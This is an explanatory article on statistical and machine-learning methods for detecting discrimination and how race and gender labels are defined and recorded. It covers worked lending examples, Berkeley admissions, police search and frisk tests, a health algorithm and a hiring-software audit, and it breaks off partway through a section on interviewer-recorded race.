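# Detecting bias with AI without treating race and gender as fixed essences

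## What does it mean to treat a category as a fixed essence?

Discrimination detection is the search for evidence that a decision-maker, human or automated, treats people worse because of their race, sex or another social classification. Banks, employers, regulators and researchers do much of this work with statistics and machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past records. Usually, an analyst sorts loan applicants or job candidates by race or sex and looks for a disparity, which is any difference between the groups in outcomes or error rates, whatever its cause. This requires a group label, the value recorded or estimated for each person in the dataset. The label stands in for membership of a protected category, a social classification that the law forbids as a basis for certain unequal treatment.

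Many scholars of race and gender distrust a data column labeled "race" because it makes race look like a natural trait, such as height. They point out that racial categories came out of conquest, slavery, law and custom. If these scholars are right, the tools for finding discrimination rely on some of the same thinking that produced it. How far the objection applies depends on what "essence" means.

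### The belief in essences

Essentialism is the belief that members of a category share an inborn, unchanging nature that explains how they are and what they do. The modern psychological account goes back to *Psychological essentialism* (Medin and Ortony, 1989). As Ahn, Kalish and colleagues restate it, people act as if a concept had essential properties that determine what belongs to the category and cause its surface features. For example, they act as if something inside a tiger both makes it a tiger and gives it stripes.

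People can hold this belief without any idea what that something is. Medin and Ortony call this a "placeholder", which the developmental psychologist Susan Gelman explains in *Psychological essentialism in children* (2004). A child may be sure that boys and girls differ deep down without knowing how. Because people can't say what the placeholder is, researchers test for it indirectly. In one task, children hear about a newborn kangaroo that goes to live with goats and are asked whether it will hop or climb. Preschoolers typically answer that it will hop. They also apply this reasoning to people, sometimes further than adults do. Five-year-olds, for example, predict that a child switched at birth will grow up speaking the birth parents' language.

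None of this research implies that essences exist. Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, treats essentialism as a bias in how people think and gives race as an example of where it misleads. Most Americans in one survey agreed with the false statement that two people of the same race are always genetically more alike than two people of different races. The social categories that people essentialize also vary from place to place. In one comparison she reports, race essentialism rose with age among children in the United States and fell with age in Israel, while children in both countries essentialized gender much more than occupation.

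### Inborn, permanent, recorded as one value

Critics of "fixed" categories often conflate three claims: that a category has an inborn nature, that a person's membership never changes, and that an analyst can record the membership as one value. Blood type fits all three, but a home postcode fits only the third. A person has one home postcode at a time, but it isn't inborn and it can change when they move.

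People can also believe some of these claims without believing the others. Gelman reports that six- to eight-year-olds who learn that a characteristic is inborn do not conclude that it cannot change. People also essentialize age groups such as adolescents, even though people grow out of them. Researchers who analyse adults' answers statistically need at least two or three separate factors to account for the range of essentialist beliefs.

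Entering "Black" or "female" beside a name in a dataset assumes only that one value is enough for a particular purpose at a particular date. Even that assumption can be wrong, for instance when observers disagree about the race of someone whose parents are of different races. It also matters whether the person or an observer chooses the value. But the assumption doesn't involve genes, and it allows for a different value next year or in another country.

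Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies discrimination by automated systems, have sometimes gone beyond the modest claim. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2025) define a sensitive attribute as "intrinsic" to the individual, and add that such attributes are "relatively stable" and can be "uniquely ascribed" to a person. All three claims seem to appear within a few lines. The wording probably overstates what they believe. They use "intrinsic" to contrast a person's attributes with features of a neighbourhood or institution. Their examples include disability status, which people often acquire late in life, and they argue throughout that the field should look beyond such attributes.

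Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that algorithmic fairness research treats race as a "fixed attribute" of individuals when it is structural, institutional and relational. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that analysts record unequal social statuses as if they were neutral personal identities, and that political struggle keeps changing what those statuses mean. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (2023) makes a similar criticism of economics, where most empirical work on discrimination treats race like any other individual characteristic in the data, even though scholars now regard it as a social construction.

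Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make the sharpest version of this criticism in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They argue that causal models of discrimination make sense only if race and sex are inherent traits of individuals, "conceptually no different from having a size 8 foot". Their criticism is aimed at how analysts use a race or sex column once they have it, when they draw causal arrows from it and hold other variables constant. It applies much less to a simple comparison of approval rates.

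There is some evidence that naming a category encourages essentialism. In an experiment that Gelman describes, five- and seven-year-olds heard about Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Some were told that she "is a carrot-eater" and others that she eats carrots whenever she can. Children who heard the noun were more likely to think that Rose would keep the habit as an adult and against her family's wishes. A column heading in a dataset is also a noun that names a category, but the experiment doesn't show whether it has a similar effect on adult analysts.

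### What races and genders might be

*Race*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a consensus among philosophers against the old doctrine that each race has a heritable biological nature, which all and only its members share and which explains their character and behaviour. Current positions all start from the failure of that doctrine, but they differ on what, if anything, the entry in a race column refers to.

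Some philosophers still defend a biological account of race, though one that claims much less. Quayshawn Spencer argues that population geneticists have identified five human continental populations, and that the racial categories of the US government's Office of Management and Budget map onto them. On his view, at least one common American way of talking about race therefore refers to groups that biologists use successfully. This is not essentialism, because no gene or trait belongs to every member of a population and to nobody else. The standard worry is that researchers choose where to draw the lines. Genetic differences between populations are gradual, and a researcher who asks the software for four clusters gets European, Asian, Amerindian and African groups, while one who asks for two gets only African and Amerindian.

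Sceptics conclude that there are no races. Naomi Zack considers essences, geography, visible traits, genes and genealogy as possible physical bases for race, and finds that none yields the familiar groups. Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that the word "race" could only refer to groups isolated enough to have distinctive genes. The Amish might qualify, but African Americans and Asians do not, so the word fails to refer to the people it is supposed to describe. He later accepted that racial labels mark real social identities, even though the biology behind them is false.

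Someone who doubts that races exist can still believe in racial discrimination. Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, discuss Nathanial Burrage, a Black employee of FedEx whose co-workers harassed him as "the Mexican". He was not Mexican, and a court ruled against him partly for that reason, although other courts have protected people in his position. His co-workers harassed him because of what they took him to be. Singh and Wodak argue that the same explanation works when the discriminator classifies someone correctly, so discrimination by itself does not prove that races exist. An analyst who accepts this can keep the race column and read it as a record of how others see a person.

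Constructionists hold that races exist because societies made them. On the thin view, membership depends on looks and ancestry because society chose these features as the ones that count, and nothing deeper unites the members. This view is close to how people classify one another, and it makes sense of passing, in which someone successfully presents as a member of another race. Weinberger (2024), in *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science*, describes Ron Mallon's argument that if being of a race were simply being treated in a certain way, a person who passed perfectly would have changed race and would have nothing to conceal.

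On the thick view, social facts are also part of what race is. Sally Haslanger defines races as groups whose members have, or seem to have, bodily signs of a certain ancestry that mark them for a subordinate or privileged position and help to keep them there. She defines race this way because people use it to explain differences in schooling, arrests and health, and skin colour without the social position would explain little of those differences. Paul Taylor likewise defends races as real social objects, consisting of the people whom a society assigns to racial categories. Thick accounts are better at explaining how a person's race can change between countries than how someone can pass as a member of another race. A person whom Americans classify as Black might well not count as Black in Brazil, as one would expect if local institutions are part of the category.

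Charles Mills is harder to classify, because the Stanford Encyclopedia lists him as a thin constructionist and other philosophers count him as a thick one. *Passing, Traveling and Reality* (Mallon, 2004) quotes his aim for a theory of race, which would fit either view: "neither essentialist, innate, nor transhistorical, but real enough for all that".

Accounts of sex and gender divide in the same way. A thin account could base membership solely on biological features (chromosomes, hormones and anatomy). Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give a thick account of sex as a social status. They argue that much of what modellers treat as an effect of being a woman is part of what being a woman is in a given society. On this view, the expectation that women will study literature and men engineering would be part of the category itself.

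On the thin constructionist view, a dataset's race or gender column may record nearly everything there is to the category. Thick constructionists think it records only that someone is counted as Black or as a woman, and leaves out the neighbourhood, schooling and treatment that tend to go with being counted that way.

### A lender and two regions

An invented example shows why that difference matters. A lender receives 1,000 applications from two groups, A and B, in two regions. It approves 80% of applications from the north and 50% from the south, regardless of group.

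| | North: applied | North: approved | South: applied | South: approved | Total applied | Total approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 320 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Group B | 100 | 80 | 300 | 150 | 400 | 230 | 57.5% |

Within each region, A and B have the same approval rate. Overall, B's rate is 12.5 percentage points lower because three-quarters of B's applicants live in the south, where approval rates are lower, compared with only a third of A's.

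US law has two main concepts for such a case. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected category. The table shows none, but adopting the regional rule because of who lives where would be disparate treatment. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. The regional rule burdens B more, so the lender would have to justify it, perhaps by showing that southern borrowers repay less often.

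Disparate impact is now in dispute in American lending. The federal rules against credit discrimination had included a test for it since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test effective July 21, 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Two organizations, whose lawyers include the NCLC, sued over the lending rule on October 29, according to the NCLC's announcement, Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

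Disparate treatment raises a different difficulty, the word "because". Some social scientists and Supreme Court Justices define it as an outcome that race caused, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*. Researchers who take up the causal question usually begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which points stand for variables and each arrow is a claim that changing one variable would change another. The lender's graph would run:

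group → region → decision

The diagram has no direct arrow from group to decision, since the lender approves the same share of each group within a region. The arrow from group to region is a claim about history. In the United States, an obvious candidate for that history is redlining, the practice of grading districts for credit partly by the race of their residents. Tang and colleagues describe how it channelled Black households into particular neighbourhoods.

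An intervention sets one variable in the graph to a chosen value and follows what changes. Suppose an analyst sets region to "north" for every application, written do(region = north). Both groups then have an approval rate of 80%, so the gap disappears. Intervening on group is less straightforward because the result depends on whether region changes too. If the analyst switches applicants from A to B but keeps their regions the same, their approval rate stays at 70%. If the analyst lets region respond, as the first arrow implies it would, the rate falls to 57.5%. Both calculations assume that one can change group separately, an assumption called modularity that critics reject for race and sex.

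The other common tool is the potential outcome: the result that would follow under a stated condition, whether or not the condition ever occurs. Since nobody can reassign an applicant's race, researchers usually ask how a decision-maker would respond to different people or files. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, imagines a prosecutor reading an arrest file. Write y(z, v) for the charging decision when the file gives race z and other contents v, such as the place of arrest and the prior record. An effect of race is then a difference between two potential outcomes:

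y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

The prosecutor reads only one version of the file, so a researcher observes one of the two terms and has to estimate the missing one from other cases. The file's other contents, v and v′, may be the same or different. For the lender, comparing files from the same region gives an average effect of zero.

Real data can show the same pattern. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann retell the case of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Within individual departments the gap vanished, and in some women did slightly better. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places for each applicant. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop causal graphs, treats only a direct arrow from sex to admission as intentional discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this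 is at best an incomplete account of US employment law, which requires only that sex was a "motivating factor".

The lender never looked at anyone's group, and a southern applicant from A would have had the same 50% chance as her neighbour from B, but its rule still turns away a larger share of B. Repayment records from the south and the lender's reason for adopting the rule would help us judge whether it is biased. They would not settle whether living in the south merely happens to be common in group B or is part of what it is to belong to B in that society.

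## How does a program find statistical markers of bias?

A statistical marker of bias is a pattern that is evidence of discrimination but doesn't prove it. Programs mostly look for these patterns by comparing averages between groups, using a table that lists each person's group label, the decision made about them and any other recorded information. The tests differ mainly in which people they compare.

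In the formulas below, G is a person's group label. D = 1 means the decision-maker acted, for instance by approving a loan or searching a car. Y = 1 means the result of interest followed, for instance that the borrower repaid the loan or the search found drugs. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A for whom D = 1.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The plainest test compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets the loan, the job or the university place. The impact ratio divides a group's rate by the rate of the most successful group. The lender in the previous section approved 70% of group A and 57.5% of group B, so B's ratio is:

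P(D = 1 | G = B) / P(D = 1 | G = A) = 57.5% / 70% = 0.82

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 in hiring as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). This four-fifths rule doesn't cover loans, but the lender would narrowly pass it if it did.

The same figures look worse the other way up. The lender refuses 42.5% of B and 30% of A, so an applicant from B is 1.4 times as likely to leave without a loan. The ratio also ignores how many people applied. The EEOC guidelines allow for this: a smaller gap can still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. Auditors therefore often add a significance test:

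z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here s is each group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants and p is the overall approval rate. The denominator is the typical gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. Analysts usually call a gap significant when z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which happens by chance about one time in twenty. The lender's z is about 4.1, so its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the lender passes the four-fifths rule.

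The rule may not last, because the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

### Berkeley and the choice of comparison

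A gap in selection rates can arise because the groups differ in something that the decision-maker was entitled to consider. Analysts therefore compare people who share some other feature X, such as region:

P(D = 1 | G = A, X = x) − P(D = 1 | G = B, X = x)

Any gap that remains is one that X does not explain. For the lender, nothing remains within either region.

The Berkeley admissions case, in which men's overall lead vanished within departments, is the classic example of how much this step can change the answer. A teaching page, DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, gives the rates for six majors:

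| Major | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% |
| B | 63% | 68% |
| C | 37% | 34% |
| D | 33% | 35% |
| E | 28% | 24% |
| F | 6% | 7% |

Women had higher admission rates in four of the six majors. Yet across all six, the university admitted about 45% of the men and 30% of the women. About half of the men but only 7% of the women had applied to majors A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Another teaching page, the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, adjusts for this difference by weighting each major by its total number of applicants, for men and women alike. The rates become 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

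The weighted figures show whether departments favoured men over women who had applied to the same major. The university could also influence how many places each major had per applicant, and the figures don't explain why the majors that women chose had so few.

When there are many features to consider, analysts use regression, which estimates the gap that remains after adjusting for all of them at once. Researchers who make such comparisons generally assume that they have data on everything relevant, as *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) points out, but they rarely do. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of loan officers who look at payment histories that are missing from the researcher's dataset. If payment history differs by race, the regression can show discrimination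 where there is none because of omitted-variable bias.

Adding more controls can cause the opposite error, included-variable bias. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. The US Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) that the requirement had little to do with job performance and was therefore unlawful, whatever the company's motive. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the measured racial gap by adjusting away the effect of the disputed policy. Jung and colleagues make the same point about redlining. Lenders discriminated by neighbourhood, so an analyst who controlled for borrowers' neighbourhoods would find no racial discrimination. The invented lender's zero gap within each region is therefore much weaker evidence of fair lending than it seems.

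### Judging decisions by their results

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at how decisions turn out. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard, the Black applicants it accepts should repay more often than the white ones. For police searches the logic runs the other way: if officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, those searches should find drugs or weapons less often. This outcome test compares the success rates of the decisions:

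P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) and P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The outcome test, which compares how often searches of each group succeed, needs no list of controls, which helps explain its popularity, but it can mislead. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell which drivers have which chance, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. An analyst using the outcome test would conclude from the lower rate that officers were biased against Black drivers, although everyone faced the same threshold.

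A double standard affects borderline cases, but a success rate averages over everyone past the threshold, including people far past it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. In hiring, too, as *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) explains, the average performance of an employer's hires depends on both the employer's standard and how qualifications are spread within each group.

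Search rates and success rates can mislead even when considered together. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with identical figures. Officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the red searches and 44% of the blue ones. Both comparisons suggest bias against red drivers. This is correct in the first situation, where officers search red drivers who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband but search blue drivers only if the chance is at least 35%. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so the bias is against blue drivers.

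The researchers' threshold test tries to estimate the thresholds themselves. It assumes that an officer judges how likely a driver is to have contraband and searches when that probability passes a threshold, which can differ by race and police department. For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns: the average probability, the spread of probabilities and the threshold. The data provide only two figures, the search rate and the success rate. Because that is too few to determine all three unknowns, the researchers also assume that the probabilities follow a particular family of curves, and that race and department each shift those curves in a regular way.

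They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina:

| Drivers | Search rate | Success rate of searches | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The success rates for Black and white drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half the threshold for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests bias, but the threshold test shows little sign of it.

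In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which by Becker's logic would mean bias against white drivers. But the estimated search thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suspect that Black drivers more often had contraband in plain view, since stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search on that ground. Such searches usually succeed, so they would raise the success rate for Black drivers. That seems plausible, but Jung and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, acknowledge that the threshold test's results depend partly on its assumptions.

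### Comparing people at equal risk

Jung and colleagues propose a different method, risk-adjusted regression, and demonstrate it on police frisks. They first train a model on people whom officers did frisk, to estimate the chance that a frisk would turn up a weapon given everything recorded beforehand. They then compare how often officers frisked members of each group who had the same estimated risk, with no other controls:

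log odds of a frisk = θ_g + f(risk)

The odds are the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk. The function f describes how frisking varies with risk, and θ_g is the extra tendency to frisk group g, relative to white pedestrians, at any given level of risk. A feature such as a diploma or a postcode now matters only to the extent that it helps predict the outcome, which deals with included-variable bias. Finally, the researchers calculate how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

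The data cover 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white people. A "kitchen sink" regression, which controls for nearly everything on the officers' forms, reduced this ratio to about 1.2, but among people of equal risk it was about 2.

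The risk-adjusted figure is higher than even the raw one because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon. An estimated 2.7% of them were, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped. The kitchen-sink figure is low because it controls for features such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races than others but which barely help predict whether someone has a weapon.

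The low figure isn't simply a mistake, though. The researchers also simulated stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the other recorded features but not directly on race. The kitchen-sink regression correctly found no disparate treatment, but it missed a substantial disparate impact, which arose because the simulated officers relied on features that burdened minorities without identifying weapons very well. Risk-adjusted regression estimated that impact almost exactly.

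For the invented lender, the result would depend on how likely applicants in each region are to repay. If all northern and southern applicants are equally likely to repay, the whole 12.5-point gap remains. If region accounts for all the differences in risk, comparing applicants at equal risk is the same as comparing them within regions, and the gap disappears.

The method works best when a decision has one clear aim and someone has measured whether it succeeded. Frisks fit well because they are meant to find weapons and officers record whether they did. But the risk model learns only from people whom officers chose to frisk, perhaps for reasons they didn't record. The researchers found that the disparity would remain even if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

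Comparing people at the same level of risk does not always show which group fared worse. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but at high risk the order reversed. The overall result therefore depends on how an analyst averages across risk levels.

### Calibration, errors and the wrong target

Many decision-makers now rely on a predictive score, which analysts can test directly. A score S is calibrated within groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to:

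P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

If borrowers from B repay more often than borrowers from A with the same score, the score underrates B.

A program can also compare how often a decision-maker makes mistakes about each group. For a lender, let Y = 1 mean that an applicant would repay if given a loan. The false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = g), is the share of a group's good borrowers whom the lender refuses. The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), is the share of its bad borrowers whom the lender approves. An error-rate gap is a difference between groups in either rate.

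A calibrated score can still produce large gaps in error rates between groups. Suppose the invented lender now gives every northern applicant a score of 80% and every southern applicant 50%, and that people in both groups would repay at those rates. If it lends only in the north, it refuses 100 of the 420 people in group A who would have repaid, or 24%. In group B it refuses 150 of 230, or 65%, because good borrowers in B are more likely to live in the south, where they get the same score as neighbours who would default. Calibration and equal error rates often conflict when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, and the analyst has to decide which matters more. A real lender would also struggle to count its false negatives, since the people it refuses never get the chance to repay.

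Both tests can fail if the recorded outcome is wrong. When errors in that record differ between groups, the data has label bias, and a model trained on it learns the wrong target. The standard example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients with the same risk score from the algorithm. The Black patients were considerably sicker, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

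The researchers could see this because they had measures of illness that did not depend on cost. An auditor who checked the scores only against spending would have relied on the same flawed measure as the algorithm. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer and the researchers developed a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

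### When pooling hides a gap

In a more recent case, involving software that screens job applicants, the result depended on how researchers grouped the decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of nearly 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

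Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not use résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

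Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, between Black and white applicants, is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had published a similar result earlier.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because several hundred tests would produce some significant results by chance, they also applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

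On this basis, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These jobs were often popular, receiving 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group for each of these jobs, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

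*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary from Stanford HAI, explains the discrepancy with two hypothetical jobs. To add our own numbers, suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. The software recommends 60% of white applicants for both jobs, but 80% of Black applicants for the warehouse job and 40% for the finance job. When the two jobs are pooled, each group has a 60% recommendation rate, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 1, but for the finance job alone it is 0.67.

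Splitting the data revealed gaps in this study, whereas at Berkeley it made one disappear. A program can do either calculation, but someone has to decide which unit to analyze. Bommasani and colleagues argue for analyzing each job position separately, because US guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job and are meant to identify individual employers that discriminate. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but its official guidance appears to have auditors merge data from several employers, which could hide the disparities the study found.

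The study's results would justify an investigation more than a final judgment, because the researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also studied only one vendor, whose games may work differently from software that reads résumés.

Another of their measures, how often people are rejected everywhere they apply, needs no group labels. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than expected if the models' decisions were independent. The researchers also reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the rate there was close to what independent decisions would produce. When employers share a vendor, some people may therefore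 be rejected repeatedly, whatever their race.

### What the tests assume about groups

The other tests need a value of G for each person, and often nobody has recorded one. About 60% of the applicants in the hiring study gave no race. Bommasani and colleagues chose not to estimate the missing labels and expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result. The applicants who did answer chose from a list based on US government categories, although the most common city in the data was London. The groups are also set in advance under the EEOC guidelines, where employers are supposed to keep records by sex and for Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and white applicants.

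The formulas would work with any other list. A program could compute an impact ratio for people born on odd and even days of the month, and the arithmetic would be the same as for a comparison between Black and white applicants. To this extent the tests don't rely on essences. They require that each person has a label, but they contain no theory of what the label means or why it matters. Analysts bring in a theory, often without stating it, when they choose what to hold equal. For example, an analyst who controls for region in the lender's data has treated living in the south as separate from belonging to group B.

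## Where do group labels come from, and what do they measure?

The tests in the previous section take each person's group label as given, but these labels come from different sources. Applicants in the hiring study ticked a box themselves. A police officer may record the race he perceives, and a bank that never asked may estimate a customer's race from a surname and an address. All three values can end up in a column headed "race", although they measure different things and sometimes differ for the same person.

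### One word, several measurements

Hanna and colleagues adapt a list of the "dimensions" of race from the sociologist Wendy Roth. Researchers measure each one differently and use it for different purposes:

| Measurement | Where the value comes from | What it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | The person's own words | Voting, friendships, attitudes |
| Self-classification | The person's choice from a fixed list | Population change, rates of disease |
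| Observed race, by appearance | An observer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, after contact | An observer who has also heard a name or an accent | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
| Reflected race | The person's belief about how others see them | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin tone, hair or facial features | Discrimination, policing, health care |

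Ancestry is missing because many biomedical researchers object to calling genetic ancestry "race". A DNA test estimates where a person's ancestors came from, which is poor evidence of how an employer or police officer would classify them.

A person's race can be classified differently depending on who does the classifying. Nathanial Burrage, a Black FedEx employee, was harassed by co-workers as "the Mexican", so his self-classified race differed from the race they observed. An analyst who sorted harassment complaints by self-classified race would have missed what his co-workers were reacting to. In health research, people's own answers sometimes differ from their medical records, and their death certificates may list yet another race.

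Official records can contain any of these measurements, and users of the data often can't tell which. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and reported that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. The race labels came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which treated "Hispanic" as a race. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had classified people. Officers could have asked the defendants, looked at them or copied an older file. ProPublica's finding may be right, but nobody knows whether it compares defendants by the race they called themselves or by the race officers took them to be. Researchers have since reanalysed the data many times.

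### Answers that change

US census interviewers used to decide which race to record for each person. In 1960 the census began asking people to identify their own race, a change the demographer Matthew Snipp called a "fundamental redefinition of race". The list of choices has also changed. A 1977 federal directive set out five groups, one of them Hispanic. A 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity, separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people choose more than one race. *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) mentions a person whom the census could have recorded as "Hindu" in 1920, "White" in 1940, "Other" in 1960 and "Asian" in 1980.

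People also change their answers when the list of categories stays the same. *Ethnoracial Transformations?* (Anders, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) linked the 2010 census answers of about 22.9 million adults to their answers in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly survey. When answers were sorted into 14 combinations of race and Hispanic origin, 6.9% of people had changed category by their latest survey between 2010 and 2019. An earlier comparison of the 2000 and 2010 censuses found that 6.1% had changed.

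Consistency varied widely by group. More than 98% of non-Hispanic white people gave the same answer both times, as did 93% of non-Hispanic Black people and about 86% of non-Hispanic Asian people. Multiracial people were far less consistent, and 36% of those who were not Hispanic later identified as white alone. Some of the inconsistency has little to do with anyone's sense of identity. People who filled in both forms in 2010 also gave different answers, so the form itself seems to matter.

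Changes on this scale are only a modest problem for a comparison of Black and white applicants. If they are unrelated to the decision, they usually make a gap look smaller. If 7% of the invented lender's applicants in each group carried the other group's label by accident, the measured gap in approval rates would shrink from 12.5 percentage points to about 10.6. The changes would be a much bigger problem for an analyst studying multiracial applicants.

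New procedures can also greatly change a group's recorded size without a similar change in the population. The share of Americans the census counted as multiracial rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, according to Ventura and Flores in *The “Rise” of Multiracials?* In 2020 the Census Bureau started treating a Latin American origin as a race if someone wrote it in the box for "some other race". A respondent who wrote both Korean and Costa Rican would have counted as Asian in 2010 and as multiracial in 2020. Anders and colleagues found that about 80% of the people counted as both Hispanic and multiracial in 2020 had been counted as Hispanic and white in 2010.

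Two Princeton sociologists argued that such reclassification explains most of the increase. According to The Independent, the Bureau replied that millions more people had reported several races and that its method revealed the complex way people identify themselves. But the effects of better questions and new coding are hard to separate. The number of people who were white alone fell by 8.6% while the number who were white and another race rose by 316%, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021) attributed these changes largely to a combination of improved questions, processing and coding. An auditor who compared a firm's multiracial workforce with the local population before and after 2020 could therefore find a shortfall that the firm had done nothing to cause.

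### Race as interviewers recorded it

Accidental changes in a label matter less than changes that depend on how a person's life is going. Saperstein and Penner found signs of the second kind in a national survey that began in 1979 with 12,686 Americans aged 14 to 22. At the end of almost every interview until 1998, the interviewer marked the respondent as black, white or other, usually after hearing about the respondent's income, job and marriage.

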